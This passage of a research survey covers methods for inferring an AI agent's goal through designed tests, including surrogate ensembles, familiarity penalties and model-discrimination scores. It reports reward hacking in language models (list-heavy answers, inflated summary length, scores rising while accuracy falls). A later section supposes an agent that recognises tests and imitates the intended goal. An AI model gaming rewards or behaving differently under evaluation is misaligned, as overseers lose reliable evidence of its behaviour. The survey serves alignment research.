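Language-model researchers tried this remedy earlier against reward hacking, in which a model exploits the flaws of a reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences for each task. The resulting 25 reward models per size and task had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

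The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarization test, the reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with a summary the summarizing model had produced without any selection.

| Reward model used to choose | Chosen summary preferred |
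|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

Plain averages were usually at or near the top, and more pessimistic scores had a slight advantage only with smaller models.

Ensembles did not stop every kind of reward hacking. After training on an ensemble's average score, an assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, although only 8 percent of answers in the human preference data were lists. A summarizer's output doubled in length. The reward models had all learned to associate lists with quality in the first case and length with quality in the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that several evaluators gave a smoother reward signal than one but didn't prevent a late collapse, in which the evaluators' combined score kept rising while the model's accuracy on math problems fell.

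Training a language model applies much more optimization pressure than choosing one test, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever the reward models overrate. Choosing the best of a set of answers is more like searching for a test, and ensembles gave a modest but consistent improvement in that setting. A search that builds mazes step by step to raise the score would be more like training.

### Making surrogates differ

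These results suggest that variation early in training helps more than variation at the end. Surrogates fine-tuned from one common network inherit its errors. Giving each surrogate a different subset of the training levels would add variation, but *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) notes that this can make an ensemble of neural networks worse, because each one learns from fewer examples. Random starting weights and a random order of examples already make the networks differ.

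Another option is to vary features that stayed constant in training. If some coin surrogates train with yellow coins and others with blue ones, they may respond differently to a yellow lamp, and that spread can reveal the problem. But the experimenter has to think of color first, and the surrogates' training history then differs more from the real agent's. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as an open problem to encourage diversity without knowing in advance which features matter. One common method gives later networks extra practice on earlier networks' mistakes, but this helps little when the earlier networks make almost none.

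Greater diversity can also stop errors from cancelling between goals. An experimenter can preserve the cancellation by training surrogates in matched pairs. The first coin surrogate and the first right-end surrogate share a seed, a network design and a set of levels, the second pair shares a different seed, design and set of levels, and so on. The experimenter then computes the gap within each pair and measures how much the gaps vary across pairs.

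Even a varied ensemble will miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A set of five surrogates would include such an agent about 1 percent of the time, so the real agent may behave in a way that no surrogate for its goal predicts.

### Selecting with one half, scoring with the other

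An experimenter can split each ensemble in two, use one half to find the test with the largest predicted gap, and use the other half to estimate the gap at that test. If the errors of the two halves are independent and average zero, the second half's estimate is unbiased, because that half wasn't used to choose the test.

When half of the surrogates are used to select a test and the other half to score it, errors that both halves share remain in the estimate. Suppose a search covers 1,000 tests that can't distinguish the goals, and each half has one surrogate per goal. If the errors in the two halves' predicted gaps have a correlation of 0.5, the selecting half overestimates the gap on the chosen test by 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the scoring half still overestimates it by 1.6.

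Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best answer and others to score it. The others scored the answer lower than the selecting model did, and those from a different pretraining run scored it much lower than those that shared the selecting model's run. The surrogates used for scoring should therefore differ from those used for selection in more than their last stage of training.

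Using half of the surrogates to choose a test and the other half to score it corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice. If the first half is used to select an unfamiliar maze where the predicted disagreement is useless, the second half can only show that the disagreement is smaller than it looked. The choice also becomes less reliable, because averaging over half of the surrogates removes less error than averaging over all of them.

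The experimenter may reject a test that scores badly and try the next one. But if they score 20 finalists and keep the best, they have used the scoring half of the surrogates to select the test, so its score is again too high. The bias is smaller than before because this second search covers 20 tests instead of thousands. A third group of surrogates could give an unbiased score, but it would take more compute.

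### Spread that isn't error

Surrogates for the same goal may differ because the goal allows different behavior. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) trained four robot-navigation policies with the same reward and a bonus for acting differently from one another. The policies took different routes to the same destination. When the bonus was too large, they reached the destination much less often.

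Suppose a coin lies behind a pillar and the routes to the left and right are equally short. Two coin surrogates always go left and two always go right, while all four surrogates for another goal stand still. This is an excellent test because any movement indicates that the agent's goal is the coin. But the coin surrogates disagree as much as possible about "goes left", so the pessimistic gap for that action is below zero. The information score is computed over all three actions, so it is still a full bit at even prior odds. Alternatively, the experimenter can record whether the agent reaches the coin instead of which way it goes, since all the coin surrogates agree about that outcome.

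Golan and colleagues interpret variation similarly in their vision research. They suggest training several copies of each network and treating each copy as the counterpart of one person, so that a model predicts a range of responses. Applied to goals, this approach would predict a range of agents that all seek the coin.

The experimenter still has to separate surrogates that pursue the goal in different ways from surrogates that failed to learn it. The agents that went to the yellow gem had learned to seek something other than the line, so they don't belong in an ensemble for "reach the line".

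### What it costs

Training five surrogates for each of 20 candidate goals requires 100 policies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed about 40 hours of graphics-processor time to train one agent in the original maze game, and about 40 minutes in a simplified version with small mazes and no dead ends. At those rates, 100 policies would take 4,000 hours in the original game or about 67 hours in the simplified one. Running the jobs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, so work on this scale is feasible for small agents. It would take far more computation for a large language model.

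Ensembles take less compute when their members share part of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs for reward models, including a large network with several small output layers and one with small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. In an experiment it cites, adapters protected against reward hacking better than separate output layers. Researchers can also average the weights of several networks into one. This may improve the prediction, but it leaves only one prediction, so researchers can't measure the spread between networks.

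Zamyatin and colleagues measured how much disagreement remains in two methods that need little compute: dropout, described earlier, and BatchEnsemble, which scales shared weights differently for each member.

| Method | Disagreement on familiar images | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.277 |
| Dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 |

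BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, and the method was no better than a single network at recognizing the house numbers as unfamiliar. Its inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. Dropout kept some of the disagreement, but in Shin and colleagues' preference-learning experiments, using it to choose questions usually did worse than choosing them at random.

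An experimenter can also save computation by training only one surrogate per goal at first, for a total of 20 policies. If early tests leave four plausible goals, training four more surrogates for each brings the total to 36 instead of 100. Each early elimination then depends on a single surrogate, so at this stage the experimenter should eliminate goals only with tests whose outcome doesn't depend on a surrogate's details, such as whether the agent takes a coin one step away.

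## What is gained and lost by penalizing unfamiliar states?

Disagreement within an ensemble is only an indirect sign that a state is unfamiliar, and it fails when all the surrogates share an error. An experimenter can also measure unfamiliarity directly, by fitting a model to familiar states and lowering the score of any test that the model rates as unlikely. The penalized score of a state s is

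J(s) + λ log p(s),

where J(s) is the value of the test, such as its expected information gain, p(s) is its likelihood under the model of familiar states, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Here are the scores of three invented tests at three values of λ.

| Test | J | log p | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.02 | −2 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.38 |
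| Somewhat unusual | 0.50 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Strange | 0.65 | −14 | 0.65 | −0.05 | −2.15 |

Without a penalty, the search picks the strange state, whose high value may be mostly surrogate error. At λ = 0.05, it picks the somewhat unusual state. At λ = 0.2, it picks the familiar state, from which the experimenter would learn almost nothing.

The somewhat unusual state scores highest for any λ between about 0.019 and 0.12, but this range depends on the scales of J and log p. For a test with several steps, log p is a sum over the steps, so the same λ usually penalizes a long test more than a short one. To tune λ, the experimenter would need to know the true disagreement for some tests.

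### The cost of a strong penalty

The candidate goals are all still possible because they lead to the same behavior in the agent's training states. If p measures similarity to those states, the penalty is largest for the tests that could distinguish between the goals. With a very large λ, the search returns an ordinary training level, where the experimenter already knows what the agent does.

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, leaving out the ten unfamiliar ones raised the top-scoring state's expected true gap from 1.1 to 3.1. That example assumed that true gaps were equally large in familiar and unfamiliar states. Suppose instead the familiar states resemble the agent's training states, so their true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than 1. The largest predicted gap among them is then about 1.0. Multiplying it by the shrinkage factor, 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1, gives an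 expected true gap of 0.1. The top-scoring unfamiliar state still has an expected true gap of 0.5, so leaving out the unfamiliar states now reduces the expected true gap by about four fifths.

With these error sizes, leaving out the unfamiliar states helps when the standard deviation in the familiar states is above about 0.24 and hurts when it is below. The unfamiliar state is still a poor test, because its predicted gap is ten times its expected true gap and the experimenter would interpret the result using the same faulty predictions. The experimenter needs states where the goals differ and the surrogates are accurate.

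### Three meanings of "familiar"

A state may resemble the surrogates' training states, the agent's training states, or the states the agent will encounter in deployment. Penalizing unfamiliar states has a different effect in each case.

| Penalty on states unlike | What it helps to avoid | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogates' training states | Predictions that the surrogates' training does not support | Good tests outside the range of that training |
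| The agent's training states | States where the agent may be clumsy or erratic | Most tests that could separate the goals |
| Deployment states | Tests with little bearing on the agent's use | Artificial tests that isolate one goal from another |

The optimizer's curse comes from errors in the surrogates' predictions, so the penalty should apply to states unlike the surrogates' training states. This helps only if the surrogates' training states differ from the agent's. If the experimenter trains the surrogates on the agent's training levels, the penalty again removes the useful tests.

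A better approach is to train the surrogates on more varied levels. If those levels have coins in many places, a maze with the coin at the left end will be familiar to the surrogates but still new to the agent. The search can then select that maze with little or no penalty.

Any test outside the agent's training will have some surrogate error, because the surrogates have experience that the agent lacks. A coin surrogate that has practiced in mazes with the coin on the left might go left with probability 0.95, while a real coin-seeker that has only ever found coins on the right might do so with probability 0.7. Penalizing states that are new to the agent would avoid this error only by discarding the test.

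Research on offline optimization, in which a program searches for good designs using only a fixed set of past results, supports training the surrogates on wider data. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), Lyu, Tan and colleagues derived an upper limit on how often a learned model ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The most important term in this limit is the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs. When they trained three models on only the worst 60 percent of designs, all three made more ranking errors farther from the data. Their method, which trains mainly on pairs of one high-scoring and one lower-scoring design, had the best average rank among seven methods on five benchmark tasks.

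Lyu and colleagues also conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions when the best designs lie far from the data. An experimenter who trains surrogates has more freedom, because a simulator can generate new mazes and reward a surrogate for reaching the coin in them. This extends the range of mazes in which the surrogates can pursue their goals competently, but it does not provide data on how an agent with a different training history would behave in those mazes.

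The extra training need not cover every possible maze. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review problems in which a model can learn almost all values accurately but no method can find a good solution from the same kind of data. Such a model can still be wrong near the best solutions. They prove that, for several standard search methods, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the search takes. An experimenter could therefore run the search, add the mazes it visits to the surrogates' training levels, retrain the surrogates and search again. The search will follow a different path with the new surrogates, so this may take several rounds.

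### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, the closest working system. ReQueST uses the penalized score to choose questions to ask a user about rewards, but it does not test an agent whose goal is unknown. In all the experiments, a program with access to the true rewards took the place of the user.

The system first explores an environment at random and learns a model of its states and how actions change them. It then uses this model to construct hypothetical behavior. In the two control tasks, the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. After enough rounds, an agent plans its actions using the predicted rewards.

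In each round, ReQueST constructs behavior for up to four objectives:

- to maximize disagreement among the networks;
- to maximize predicted reward, which turns up behavior that the networks overrate;
- to minimize predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states;
- to maximize the distance from behavior that the user has already labeled.

The second objective is designed to find errors. In a navigation task, the first queries with high predicted reward lay in a corner beyond the goal, because the networks wrongly predicted that going farther in the same direction was good. The user labeled these states neutral, and later queries clustered inside the goal. The wrong prediction was useful because the user's answer corrected it, whereas an agent's behavior in a goal test can't correct a wrong prediction.

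Reddy and colleagues used three domains and varied λ in each.

| Domain | Training environment | Test environment | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| 2D navigation | Start in the lower left corner | Start in the upper right corner, near a trap | 0 |
| Car Racing video game | Ordinary starting states | The same | Infinite |

When λ is infinite, the learned model of the environment determines every next state, so a query can't include an impossible move. When λ is 0, a query can jump to any state the system can represent.

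The navigation result followed from the experiment's design, and the researchers tested only the two extreme values of λ, as a sanity check. Each query was a single step from the starting corner, and a step the agent could actually take covered at most 1 percent of the map's width. With an infinite λ, every query was realistic, but none could reach the trap on the other side of the map, so the system couldn't learn that the trap was unsafe. With λ = 0, the system learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the final agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on queries from real behavior in the training environment failed 75 percent of the time.

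In the digit task, the model of familiar images was trained on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only 5 to 9. The digits needed for the test environment therefore counted as familiar. A model trained only on 5 to 9 would probably have steered the queries away from them. This shows the benefit of defining "familiar" more broadly than the training environment.

In Car Racing, unconstrained queries were hard to understand, even with a large finite λ. The researchers therefore started each query from a real state and had the learned model supply the next states. The training and test environments were also alike, so unusual queries were less useful. In the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behavior, and sometimes worse, when the researchers measured performance in the training environment instead of the test environment.

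The best values of λ in ReQueST do not carry over to goal tests. The penalty there keeps queries understandable and realistic, but the simulated user answers correctly however strange the query is. Reddy and colleagues could also compare settings by measuring performance against the true rewards. Still, the results show that no single penalty strength suits every task and that a strong penalty is most harmful when the important states lie outside the training environment.

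### Limits on distance

Instead of subtracting a penalty, an experimenter can reject every test beyond a certain distance from the surrogates' training states. In the example at the start of this section, rejecting tests with log p below −10 removes the strange state, so the somewhat unusual one is chosen. A cutoff of −5 would leave only the familiar state, so the experimenter still has to choose the cutoff well.

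Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) used a limit of this kind in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*. They calculated each candidate's average distance from its 20 nearest training examples and rejected any candidate whose distance was greater than that of 95 percent of a separate set of ordinary examples. Of 16,384 wing shapes, 13,418 passed at all three flight speeds.

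In their results, error margins near the training data had to be about 2.9 times the ensemble's own measure of uncertainty to cover all the relevant outputs in 95 percent of cases. In the most distant group, they had to be about 6 times that measure, so the ensemble's uncertainty understated the error more severely far from the training data.

The researchers selected 20 wings and simulated each at three speeds. In 58 of the 60 simulations, the results fell within the predicted margins. The searches in *WingBench* did worse at low lift, but this task was easier because the simulator was much simpler and the search stayed within the ranges of wing dimensions and flight conditions covered by the training data. The error margins also contributed, so the distance limit doesn't fully explain the result.

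In goal tests, the effect of penalizing unfamiliar states depends on how the experimenter measures distance from familiar ones. Moving a coin changes a few pixels in an image of a maze, while a new background changes nearly all of them. A pixel-based limit could therefore exclude a maze with a harmless new background but allow one with a yellow lamp that every coin surrogate misclassifies as a coin.

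### Models that learn to be pessimistic

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built the penalty into the predictive model itself. During training, they start from known designs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the predicted score. They then train the model to lower its predictions for the resulting designs and raise them for the known ones. The model minimizes

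prediction error on the data + α × (average prediction at designs found by the search − average prediction on the data).

If α is too small, the model still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data, the same problem as with λ. To make α easier to choose, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on the difference between the two averages and adjusted α automatically during training to meet it. They also gave the final search the same number of steps as the searches used in training, so that it would stay among designs for which training had lowered the model's predictions. Their method was the best on four of seven design tasks.

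This method doesn't transfer easily to goal tests. Lowering every surrogate's probability of going left would not reliably lower the predicted gap, because the gap is a difference between two probabilities. The experimenter would have to train a separate model of the gap on states where the true gap is known. The obvious candidates are the agent's training states, where the true gap is close to zero. A model trained to match those values and to make lower predictions elsewhere would predict little disagreement anywhere.

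### Balancing the whole set of tests

R-IDeA, a selection rule from Tang and colleagues, scores a new measurement partly by what it adds to the measurements already chosen. The rule is meant for fitting a model that will later make predictions over a known range of inputs, so "familiar" here means similar to those inputs.

The rule relies on the effect described earlier, in which the error from fitting limited data partly offsets the model's own error. Suppose the best version of a model overpredicts by 0.3 at some input. The squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.01 if fitting adds an error of −0.2, and 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.25 if it adds +0.2.

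R-IDeA multiplies three quantities:

expected information gain × (1 − λ × D_new ÷ D_old) × S.

D_old is the distance between the inputs chosen so far and the deployment inputs, and D_new is the same distance after adding the candidate. With λ = 0.5, the second factor is 0.75 if the candidate halves the distance and 0.5 if it leaves the distance unchanged. An unusual candidate can therefore score well if it brings the chosen set as a whole closer to the deployment inputs.

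S is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether measuring at the candidate input would help the errors cancel. Calculating this exactly would require knowing the true function, so S is based on a second model that fits the existing data but differs from the current one. S is high where the two models disagree by more than a chosen threshold.

The rule was tested with three wrong models. The first fitted a straight line to a curve, the second located sound sources using wrong assumptions about signal strength, and the third predicted drug levels in blood using the wrong pattern of absorption. R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three main comparisons. But in the sound and drug experiments, the inputs it measured were the least similar to the deployment inputs, so staying close to them was not the main reason for its success in those two cases.

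R-IDeA did worse than random choice under some settings. In the sound experiment, this happened with λ = 1, though R-IDeA still did better than information gain alone. It happened again when Tang and colleagues made the straight-line model more wrong and gave similarity little weight. They leave the automatic choice of settings to future work.

A goal experiment does not involve fitting a curve, so the cancellation of errors has no direct counterpart. An experimenter could still judge the set of tests as a whole, for example by penalizing a test with strange lighting more heavily if the set already includes two such tests.

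### When likelihood is a poor measure of familiarity

A likelihood model can rate an unfamiliar state as more likely than its own training data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a well-known case in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, which makes simple images especially prone to this problem.

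*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the states with the highest likelihood are not the typical ones. For example, if a state consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, its likelihood is highest when every number is zero. A real state almost never looks like that, because the squares of its numbers add up to about 1,000. The log-likelihood of the all-zero state is about 500 higher than that of a typical state. Even when weighted by λ = 0.05, that difference gives the all-zero state a 25-point advantage, while a test between two goals can provide at most 1 bit of information.

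A search that maximizes the penalized score would favor states whose likelihood the model overestimates, for the same reason that it favors states with overestimated disagreement. In a maze task, it might choose blank or nearly empty mazes that neither surrogate was trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues propose a typicality test, which flags states with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. It detected unfamiliar data in several difficult cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* instead corrects the likelihood for complexity, and reports results comparable to or better than the best methods of the time. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue that the failure of a likelihood test does not necessarily mean the underlying model is wrong,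 and that the same model may work well with a better test.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that the problem also affects variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers. ReQueST used one for handwritten digits, with only eight numbers per image. With so few numbers, the log-likelihood would be only about 4 higher at the center than at a typical point if the numbers followed the assumed normal distribution. Compressing states this way reduces the problem, but it can also discard the detail that makes a state unfamiliar.

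Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure surrogate error. Surrogates may predict well in a maze with an unusual background and badly in an ordinary-looking maze with a slippery floor.

### Tests that the agent recognizes

A capable agent may recognize an artificial situation as a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose the developers want an agent to seek the coin, and the surrogates predict that a coin-seeker goes left with probability 0.9 and that a right-end seeker goes left with probability 0.1.

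If a right-end seeker recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and then imitates a coin-seeker, its actual probability of going left is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the likelihood ratio for a left move falls from 9 to about 1.2. Surrogates that never learned to recognize tests would not predict this, however varied their training mazes were.

For such agents, the experimenter has a reason to penalize tests that look unlike deployment, in addition to any penalty for states unfamiliar to the surrogates. This second penalty is probably unnecessary for an agent trained only on simple mazes. With a language model, the experimenter could favor tests that might come up in real use, but scoring tests by their likelihood may not measure how artificial they look to the model. If the possible goals lead to the same behavior in nearly all realistic situations, penalizing unrealistic tests will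 also remove many of the tests that could tell the goals apart.

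## How can prediction uncertainty be built into each goal hypothesis?

Penalizing a strange test lowers its score, but an experimenter who runs it anyway and updates by Bayes' rule still treats the surrogates' predictions as exact. A more thorough approach is to change the hypotheses, so that "the agent seeks the coin" covers several ways an agent with that goal might behave, some more probable than others, instead of one fixed prediction, such as a 0.95 probability of going left in a certain maze.

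### A goal with a range of behavior

Let φ stand for everything about the agent that the goal leaves open, such as its habits in dead ends. The prediction for goal g is then an average over φ:

q(a | x, g) = ∫ q(a | x, g, φ) p(φ | g) dφ,

where p(φ | g) is the probability that an agent with goal g has the details φ.

A simple way to define φ is to use an ensemble and treat each surrogate as one possible set of details. The average prediction is then the ensemble's average. The expected information gain is the information score that selected state 3 in the earlier example, where one of the surrogates for goal A contradicted two confident ones. That choice is sound if one of the surrogates matches the real agent. φ needs another option to allow for the chance that none does.

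In the maze that produced false verdicts earlier, the surrogates predict that a coin-seeker goes left with probability 0.95 and a right-end seeker with probability 0.05, but real agents with either goal go left 90 percent of the time. Suppose the experimenter thinks the surrogates have a 30 percent chance of being right about this maze. If they are wrong, the agent goes left with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The average prediction is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635 for a coin-seeker and 0.365 for a right-end seeker.

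The expected information gain of this maze falls from 0.71 bits to 0.05. In the maze with clear paths, where the experimenter might trust the surrogates 95 percent, the gain falls only from 0.53 to 0.47, so the search now picks the better maze.

The interpretation of the results changes even more. The table gives the odds in favor of the coin, starting from even odds.

| What the agent does in the bad maze | Predictions taken as exact | Surrogates trusted 30 percent |
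|---|---|---|
| Goes left in 1 run | 19 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Goes left in 3 runs out of 3 | 6,859 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Goes left in 10 runs out of 10 | 6 trillion to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Goes left in 900 runs out of 1,000 | Practically certain | Even |

In the last row, the experimenter uses the agent's behavior to correct the surrogates. A rate of 90 percent fits neither 0.95 nor 0.05, so the experimenter concludes that both surrogates are wrong here and that the maze provides no evidence about the goal. Assuming noisier choices, as Sloman and colleagues did, can't produce this correction, because such noise varies from run to run while φ stays fixed.

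The experimenter updates the goal and φ together:

p(g, φ | a) ∝ p(g) × p(φ | g) × q(a | x, g, φ).

The experimenter works out what a coin-seeker would have to be like to behave as the agent did, then does the same for a right-end seeker. A goal becomes less probable if it fits the behavior only when the experimenter assumes details about the agent that seemed unlikely beforehand. Unlike retraining the coin surrogate to match the agent, this method does not assume that the agent seeks the coin.

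How far a correction spreads depends on what φ describes. If φ is a general preference for left turns, the agent's behavior in one maze can correct the predictions for many others, but if each maze has its own φ, that behavior corrects only the predictions for the same maze.

### Information about the goal, not about φ

Once φ is uncertain, a test can be informative without helping to identify the goal. The total information splits into two parts:

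information about g and φ = information about g + average information about φ for a known g.

Suppose a maze has two identical routes to everything in it. Half of all coin-seekers always take the left route and half always take the right, and the same is true of right-end seekers. One run gives 1 bit of information about the agent's habit and none about its goal. A search for total information would rank this maze above the maze with clear paths.

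Statisticians call a quantity like φ a nuisance parameter. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) says the aim is to find observations that mainly inform us about the parameter of interest, whatever the value of the nuisance parameter. In practice, this means averaging over φ before computing the score. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) does this with an integral of the same form as the one above.

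Information about φ can still be useful later. If the experimenter finds out that the agent avoids dark passages, a second maze with a dark passage becomes much easier to interpret. A search that looks only one test ahead doesn't count this benefit. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* instead scores whole sequences of experiments by how well their combined results identify the parameters of interest, so an early test can raise the score by making a later one easier to interpret.

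### Dividing the gap by its uncertainty

Chemical engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they had several models of a reaction and could run only a few experiments. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) traces the scores for choosing experiments that came out of this work. In 1965, Hunter and Reiner proposed maximizing predicted disagreement by running the experiment where the models' predictions differ most. Box and Hill objected in 1967 that this rule ignores how uncertain the predictions are. In 1983, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed a score that divides the squared difference between predictions by its uncertainty.

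These scores apply to outcomes that are numbers with normally distributed noise. In a goal test, the outcome could be the agent's distance from the coin when it stops. Let f₁ and f₂ be the predicted values for two goals whose current probabilities are π₁ and π₂, and let σ² be the noise variance. V₁ and V₂ are the total variances, each the sum of σ² and a model variance that reflects uncertainty about φ. The scores are as follows.

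Hunter–Reiner: (f₁ − f₂)²

Box–Hill: π₁π₂ × [V₁/V₂ + V₂/V₁ − 2 + (f₁ − f₂)² × (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)]

Buzzi-Ferraris: [2σ² + (f₁ − f₂)²] ÷ (V₁ + V₂)

With more than two goals, each score is a sum over all pairs of goals. With several measured quantities, covariance matrices replace the variances, and the Hunter–Reiner score can weight each quantity separately.

The next table compares three invented tests at even odds, with a noise variance of 1. The last column shows the exact expected information gain.

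| Test | Gap | Model variances | Hunter–Reiner | Box–Hill | Buzzi-Ferraris | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, vague predictions | 4 | 9 and 9 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.24 bits |
| Narrow gap, firm predictions | 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.42 bits |
| No gap, one vague prediction | 0 | 0 and 9 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.29 bits |

The Buzzi-Ferraris score is (2 + 16) ÷ 20 = 0.9 for the wide gap and (2 + 4) ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 for the narrow gap. The Hunter–Reiner score leaves out the variances, so it ranks the wide gap higher, 16 to 4.

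The third test shows a weakness of the Box–Hill score. Both goals predict the same value, but one prediction is exact except for noise and the other is very uncertain, so V₂/V₁ is 10 and the test gets the highest score of the three. The score is so high because it comes from an upper bound on the expected drop in uncertainty about the models, as *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) explains. Olofsson and colleagues mention a 1970 objection that maximizing an upper bound rather than a lower one seems strange.

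The exact information gain of the third test isn't zero either. A result far from the shared prediction would favor the goal with the vague prediction, since the other goal's prediction gives that result almost no probability. This can be real evidence. But if the experimenter trained the right-end surrogates on fewer kinds of maze, their predictions will be vaguer for that reason alone, and any odd behavior will count as evidence that the agent seeks the right end. Giving the surrogates for each goal the same training reduces this problem.

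If the total variance is the same for both goals and at every test, all three scores give the same ranking. Adding a constant amount of uncertainty to every prediction therefore can't lower the rank of bad tests. That requires adding more uncertainty where the surrogates are worse.

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, measured the benefit of such weighting by simulating a system governed by several mechanisms, whose strengths a program had to learn from experiments. With eight mechanisms, a rule that accounted for noise and remaining uncertainty chose the best available experiment in 65 percent of 144 trials. Choosing the experiment with the largest disagreement succeeded in only 2 percent, as did a simpler rule based on unresolved questions without weighting them by uncertainty. With two mechanisms, all three rules tied in every trial. The benefit may therefore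 be small for an experimenter considering two possible goals and one unknown habit.

With more than two candidate goals, a scoring rule can favor a test that leaves some of them indistinguishable. Suppose one test has predicted values of 0, 0, 10 and 10 for four goals, and another has 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The Hunter–Reiner scores are 400 and about 222, so the first test ranks higher, although it can't separate the goals within each pair. With constant variance, the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris scores give the same ranking. If the noise is small, the second test could identify the goal in one run. Buzzi-Ferraris defended the ranking, arguing that separating two groups completely may be more useful than separating all the models partially.

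### Gaussian-process surrogates

To use these scores, an experimenter has to turn uncertainty about φ into uncertainty about each prediction. For a simple formula, the classical method multiplies the variance of an uncertain parameter by the square of the prediction's slope with respect to that parameter. But many models in engineering and medicine are long computer programs that do not supply slopes. The alternative is to run the model many times with different parameter values. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, cite a case where this took six days of computing for four models with ten parameters each. The experiments they had in mind, on how a drug moves through the body, take about one to four days.

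They replaced each costly model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through known points and attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near the known points and grows away from them. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the costly model at a range of test settings and parameter values.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. Use its slopes to compute how uncertain parameters affect each prediction.
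4. Add up the variances and score the tests.

For one parameter θ and one measured quantity, the total variance is approximately

V = σ_f² + (slope)² × σ_θ² + σ²,

where σ_f² is the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the costly model, σ_θ² is the variance of the parameter and σ² is the noise. With σ_f² = 0.5, a slope of 2 and variances of 1 for the parameter and the noise, V is 0.5 + 4 + 1 = 5.5.

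The first term explicitly accounts for surrogate error. In *GPdoemd*, Olofsson and colleagues tested its effect with four models of a chemical reaction, one of which generated the data. They repeated the experiment 500 times and paired each score with its own stopping rule. They used posterior probabilities for the Box–Hill score and a test that discards models that fit badly for the Buzzi-Ferraris score. For a third score, they used Akaike weights, which compare the models' fit and penalize extra parameters.

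| Score | Original models: right / wrong / undecided | Gaussian processes: right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Box–Hill | 86% / 14% / 0% | 96% / 4% / 0% |
| Buzzi-Ferraris | 64% / 5% / 31% | 47% / 5% / 48% |
| Akaike weights | 62% / 38% / 0% | 89% / 11% / 0% |

With the Box–Hill and Akaike scores, the Gaussian processes led to far fewer wrong verdicts. They also needed more experiments, an average of 4.3 instead of 2.6 for the Box–Hill score. Olofsson and colleagues suggest that the extra variance made the method more cautious. With the Buzzi-Ferraris score, this caution left more cases undecided but did not reduce the errors.

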